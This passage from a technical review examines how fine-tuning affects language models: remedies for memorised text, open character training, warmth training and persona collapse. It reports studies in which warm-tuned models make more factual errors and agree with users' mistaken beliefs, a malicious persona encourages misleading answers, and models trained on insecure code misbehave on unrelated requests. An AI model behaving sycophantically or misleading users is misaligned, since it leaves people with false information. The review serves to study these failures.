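A looser filter would catch more near-copies but also block more legitimate text. Even an exact-match filter can block common phrases and quotations that the user requested.

### Which remedies prevent storage?

A remedy that only makes a model output stored text less often can fail when the prompt, the sampling method or the model changes. Liu and colleagues showed this for instruction tuning, after which further fine-tuning made models reproduce long passages from books again. The table shows how each remedy affects stored text and which text it can act on.

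| Remedy | Effect on storage | Text it can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication and screening | Prevents some of it | Data not yet used in training |
| Early stopping and n-gram penalty | Reduces it | Data in the current training run |
| Goldfish loss | Leaves gaps in long passages | Data in the current training run |
| Differential privacy | Limits it for each example | Data in the current training run |
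| ParaPO | Mostly leaves the text in place | Text already memorised, including unlisted passages |
| Output vector editing | Changes weights, but removal unproven | Known passages already memorised |
| Output filter | None | Any text on the filter's list |

There is fairly direct evidence that ParaPO leaves memorized text in the model, because the version with a switch could still recite quotations when the prompt allowed it. Output vector editing is harder to classify. It changes the weights permanently, but Hakimi and colleagues don't claim that it removes the information, and a different prompt might still recover a passage.

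A developer who fine-tunes another company's model can prevent storage only for the new data, because text from pretraining is already in the weights.

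## What happens to style and range when a model is trained to have a character?

Character training can give a model a steadier and more coherent manner, but can also make it less accurate. Nobody knows how often this training makes a model repetitive, because the best-documented method was published without tests for stock phrases, a narrower range of responses or copied text.

Character training is post-training that targets how a model responds, for example with humour, warmth or curiosity. It risks causing stylistic collapse, mode collapse and parroting. It rewards a manner of speaking, and a few favourite words may be enough to earn the reward, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. The training examples often come from a small set of prompts, which leaves out many kinds of answer. The model often writes its own training text, so the same wording can recur hundreds of times, which encourages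 parroting.

### From a written constitution to a character

AI companies used character training for some time without publishing the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version. They gave each of three small chat models 11 different personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. The method has four steps:

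1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions. The student answers the same prompts without it. DPO then trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, with a β of 0.1.
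3. The student writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as one for a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.
4. The student trains on these 12,000 transcripts for one epoch of SFT.

Step 2 may teach the student GLM 4.5 Air's habits of wording along with the character. Every preferred answer comes from GLM and every rejected one from the student, so DPO also rewards any such habit that the student lacks.

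In step 3, ten requests produce 10,000 of the 12,000 transcripts. If one sentence appeared in 5% of the biographies, the model would train on it 50 times in a single epoch. Maiya and colleagues found the prose far more varied in the conversations than in the self-descriptions. They report, without giving figures, that including the conversations improved the final model's writing and reduced "model collapse". They use the term for damage from one round of training on the model's own text, not from successive generations of models.

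### What the tests measured

Maiya and colleagues compared their models with models that were given the constitution in the prompt, and with models controlled by activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal signals as it writes. An AI judge saw pairs of answers to 500 prompts and chose the answer in each pair that expressed the persona more coherently. The table shows how often the fully trained model won.

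| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's advantage over prompting is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on AI judges could make their results circular.

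To test whether the character went deeper than role-play, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas, then told the models to stop acting. The trained models stayed recognisable more often on average than the prompted or steered ones. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), prompted characters also faded towards the model's default behaviour over long conversations.

In a second test, the original model answered first and the trained model continued after the request "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 is perfect recognition, models that had only the DPO stage of training scored 0.66 to 0.84, and fully trained models scored 0.86 to 0.95.

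This is good evidence that the character persists, but a classifier can recognise a persona by its stock phrases. A sarcastic model that started every answer with "Oh, brilliant" would score well. In one published example, the impulsive Llama was asked about differential geometry before and after the final stage. Both answers opened with "Oh! Differential geometry!" and went on to "Wait, actually, did you know". One pair of answers can't show how common such repetition is.

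Some of the instructions to stop acting also asked for a neutral tone, so a model that stays sarcastic has failed to do what the user wanted. The test counts this as depth, but it may partly be a loss of steerability, which one-sided training can cause.

The researchers tested three of the personas on five standard benchmarks of general ability and concluded that only the malicious one lowered scores notably. It cut Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%, perhaps because its constitution encourages misleading answers. But both benevolent personas also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about seven points, several times the standard error. Qwen's score on another benchmark rose by more than ten points.

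These benchmarks can't detect repetition because they score the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, not text the model writes. The closest evidence on variety is an anecdote about haiku. The original Llama repeatedly wrote haiku about winter, twilight and moonlight. After the DPO stage for the humorous persona, it still wrote about snowflakes, but after the full training it compared its thoughts to popcorn. Training can evidently change a model's default imagery, but one poem doesn't show whether popcorn became the new default.

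Models trained on the same constitution become more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits by how readily each of three models adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This convergence is intended, but it could make chatbots from different companies harder to tell apart.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

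The best evidence on how long to train comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the facts, then fine-tuned five models on the results for up to ten epochs. Their warmth score uses GPT-2, an older model, to compute how much more likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". In all five models the score rose sharply for two epochs and then levelled off.

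They compared each original model with its checkpoint from epoch 2, on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above the average increase for plain questions on any of the four tests.) The warm models also agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs. Apart from an 8.6-point drop on MMLU for the smallest model, scores on MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K barely changed, so a developer who checked only those two tests would probably have missed these problems.

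Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13.

Some of the warm answers sound formulaic. In examples from an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), Qwen opened a diagnosis with "I totally get where you're coming from!", and Llama opened an answer about a drug's side effects with "I totally understand". Mistral answered a quiz question about Scottish politics by apologising for an earlier mix-up, although the question seems to have been the start of the conversation. The examples were hand-picked and the study didn't count repeated phrases, so we don't know how common such phrases were.

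### What a plateau means for choosing a checkpoint

Once the desired trait levels off, further training brings little benefit but can still do harm. The warmth models gained almost no warmth between epochs 2 and 10, though they trained on the same responses eight more times. Stopping when the trait levels off is therefore sensible, but the checkpoint may still be poor because much memorisation can happen in the first few epochs.

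Ibrahim and colleagues measured accuracy only before training and at epoch 2, so their results don't show when the errors appeared or whether they kept increasing. They also saved each model at epoch 1, and a developer might prefer that version if it had most of the warmth but fewer of the errors.

The amount of training needed varies between models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen and two Gemma models to avoid large gambles. Each model wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had a constitution in its prompt. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off, while the Gemma models changed little for the first few million tokens and then improved sharply. Stopping at the first sign of a plateau would have ended the Gemma models' training before most of their improvement.

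The same experiments show that a model can learn the format of its examples along with the behavior they are meant to teach. Dhoot and colleagues also tested models trained directly on answers to multiple-choice gambles. When asked instead to divide a budget freely, these models often answered in their old training format and put the whole budget on the gamble. Character training had the side effects of strengthening all four models' preference for immediate rewards and making the larger Gemma too cautious when a gamble was worth taking.

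### When a model plays its characters less well

Most chat models can play many characters besides their default one, and fine-tuning can damage this ability. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) studied models trained on code with hidden security flaws. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on requests unrelated to code. For comparison, they trained other copies on secure code.

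Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. The table shows the changes from the original models.

| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, 0 or 5 (originally 19%) | 48% | 73% |
| Consistency of repeated ratings, average of four models | −60% | −75% |
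| Effective number of internal dimensions, Qwen3, final layer | about −3.5% | −10.5% |

Consistency here is the inverse of the average standard deviation, so a 75% fall means repeated ratings varied about four times as much as before, and a 60% fall means about two and a half times.

The last row measures how many independent directions the model uses internally to represent differences between 1,000 characters:

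effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here λ is the variance along each direction. The calculation is the same as for the effective number of answers, with shares of variance in place of probabilities. The evidence for a loss of internal distinctions is weak, because it comes from one model with one training run per condition, and the gap between the insecure and secure versions averaged only half a percentage point over all 94 layers.

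After insecure training, the spread between the characters' average ratings rose by 70% because the ratings moved towards the extremes. The characters became cruder and less stable, but their answers didn't become more alike.

This makes persona-model collapse very different from ordinary mode collapse. Suppose the tour guide rates a statement 4 every time. The collision probability and the effective number of answers are both 1. If harmful training makes the guide answer 0 half the time and 5 the other half, the collision probability falls to 0.5 and the effective number rises to 2. A test for mode collapse would show more variety, even though the character no longer has a stable opinion.

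The secure-code control shows that much of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning itself, even on harmless data. When repeated ratings differed after training on secure code, they usually differed by one point, but gaps of two points or more were much more common after training on insecure code. How often the control gave extreme ratings depended on the questionnaire. On a personality test, GPT-4o gave slightly fewer of them after training on secure code than before, but about twice as many after training on insecure code.

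A fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, became less consistent by about the same amount with either kind of code, and both versions answered most ordinary questions with code. Costa and Vicente left it out of their main analysis. They also didn't test models trained to have a character, so the size of the effect in such models is unknown.

Training for role-play can push a model's answers towards the middle of the scale. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models take a personality test as 1,144 invented people. A version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on literary characters gave the middle rating 83.7% of the time. Its effective number of ratings per question was 1.36 out of five, compared with 3.36 before that tuning and 3.69 for real people. But on moral questions, the same tuning raised the number from 2.99 to 4.27, so a single questionnaire can be misleading.

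### What to track at each checkpoint

A trainer can use the original model, with the constitution in its prompt, as a point of comparison. It shows roughly how the character sounds before any training, so a poetic model doesn't fail a test merely for using metaphors. Running the same checks at every checkpoint then separates the three faults:

| Fault | What to sample | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
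| Stylistic collapse | Answers to several hundred unrelated prompts | How often each phrase, opening and name appears, compared with the prompted original and with human text |
| Mode collapse | Many answers to each of a few open-ended prompts | The collision gap for short answers; differences in meaning and plot for long ones |
| Parroting | Continuations of openings taken from the training transcripts | The share that match the transcript word for word, minus the share before training |

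Skobelev and colleagues define the collision gap as the model's collision probability minus the target's. The subtraction in the last row matters because a model that wrote its own training text could probably reproduce some of it before training.

The trainer also needs to track how strongly the model shows the character, how accurate it is (including with sad or mistaken users), and whether it drops the character on request. If the model has to play other roles, the trainer can repeat questions in each role to check whether that role's opinions stay stable. The best choice is the earliest checkpoint with enough of the character and acceptable results on everything else.

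Variety alone is a poor basis for that choice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's advice used an effective 2.33 of five possible personas, compared with 4.08 for people's advice. Training on human replies raised the model's figure to between 4.08 and 4.40, but the new advice was often cynical or encouraged bad habits, and people who compared the replies rejected it.
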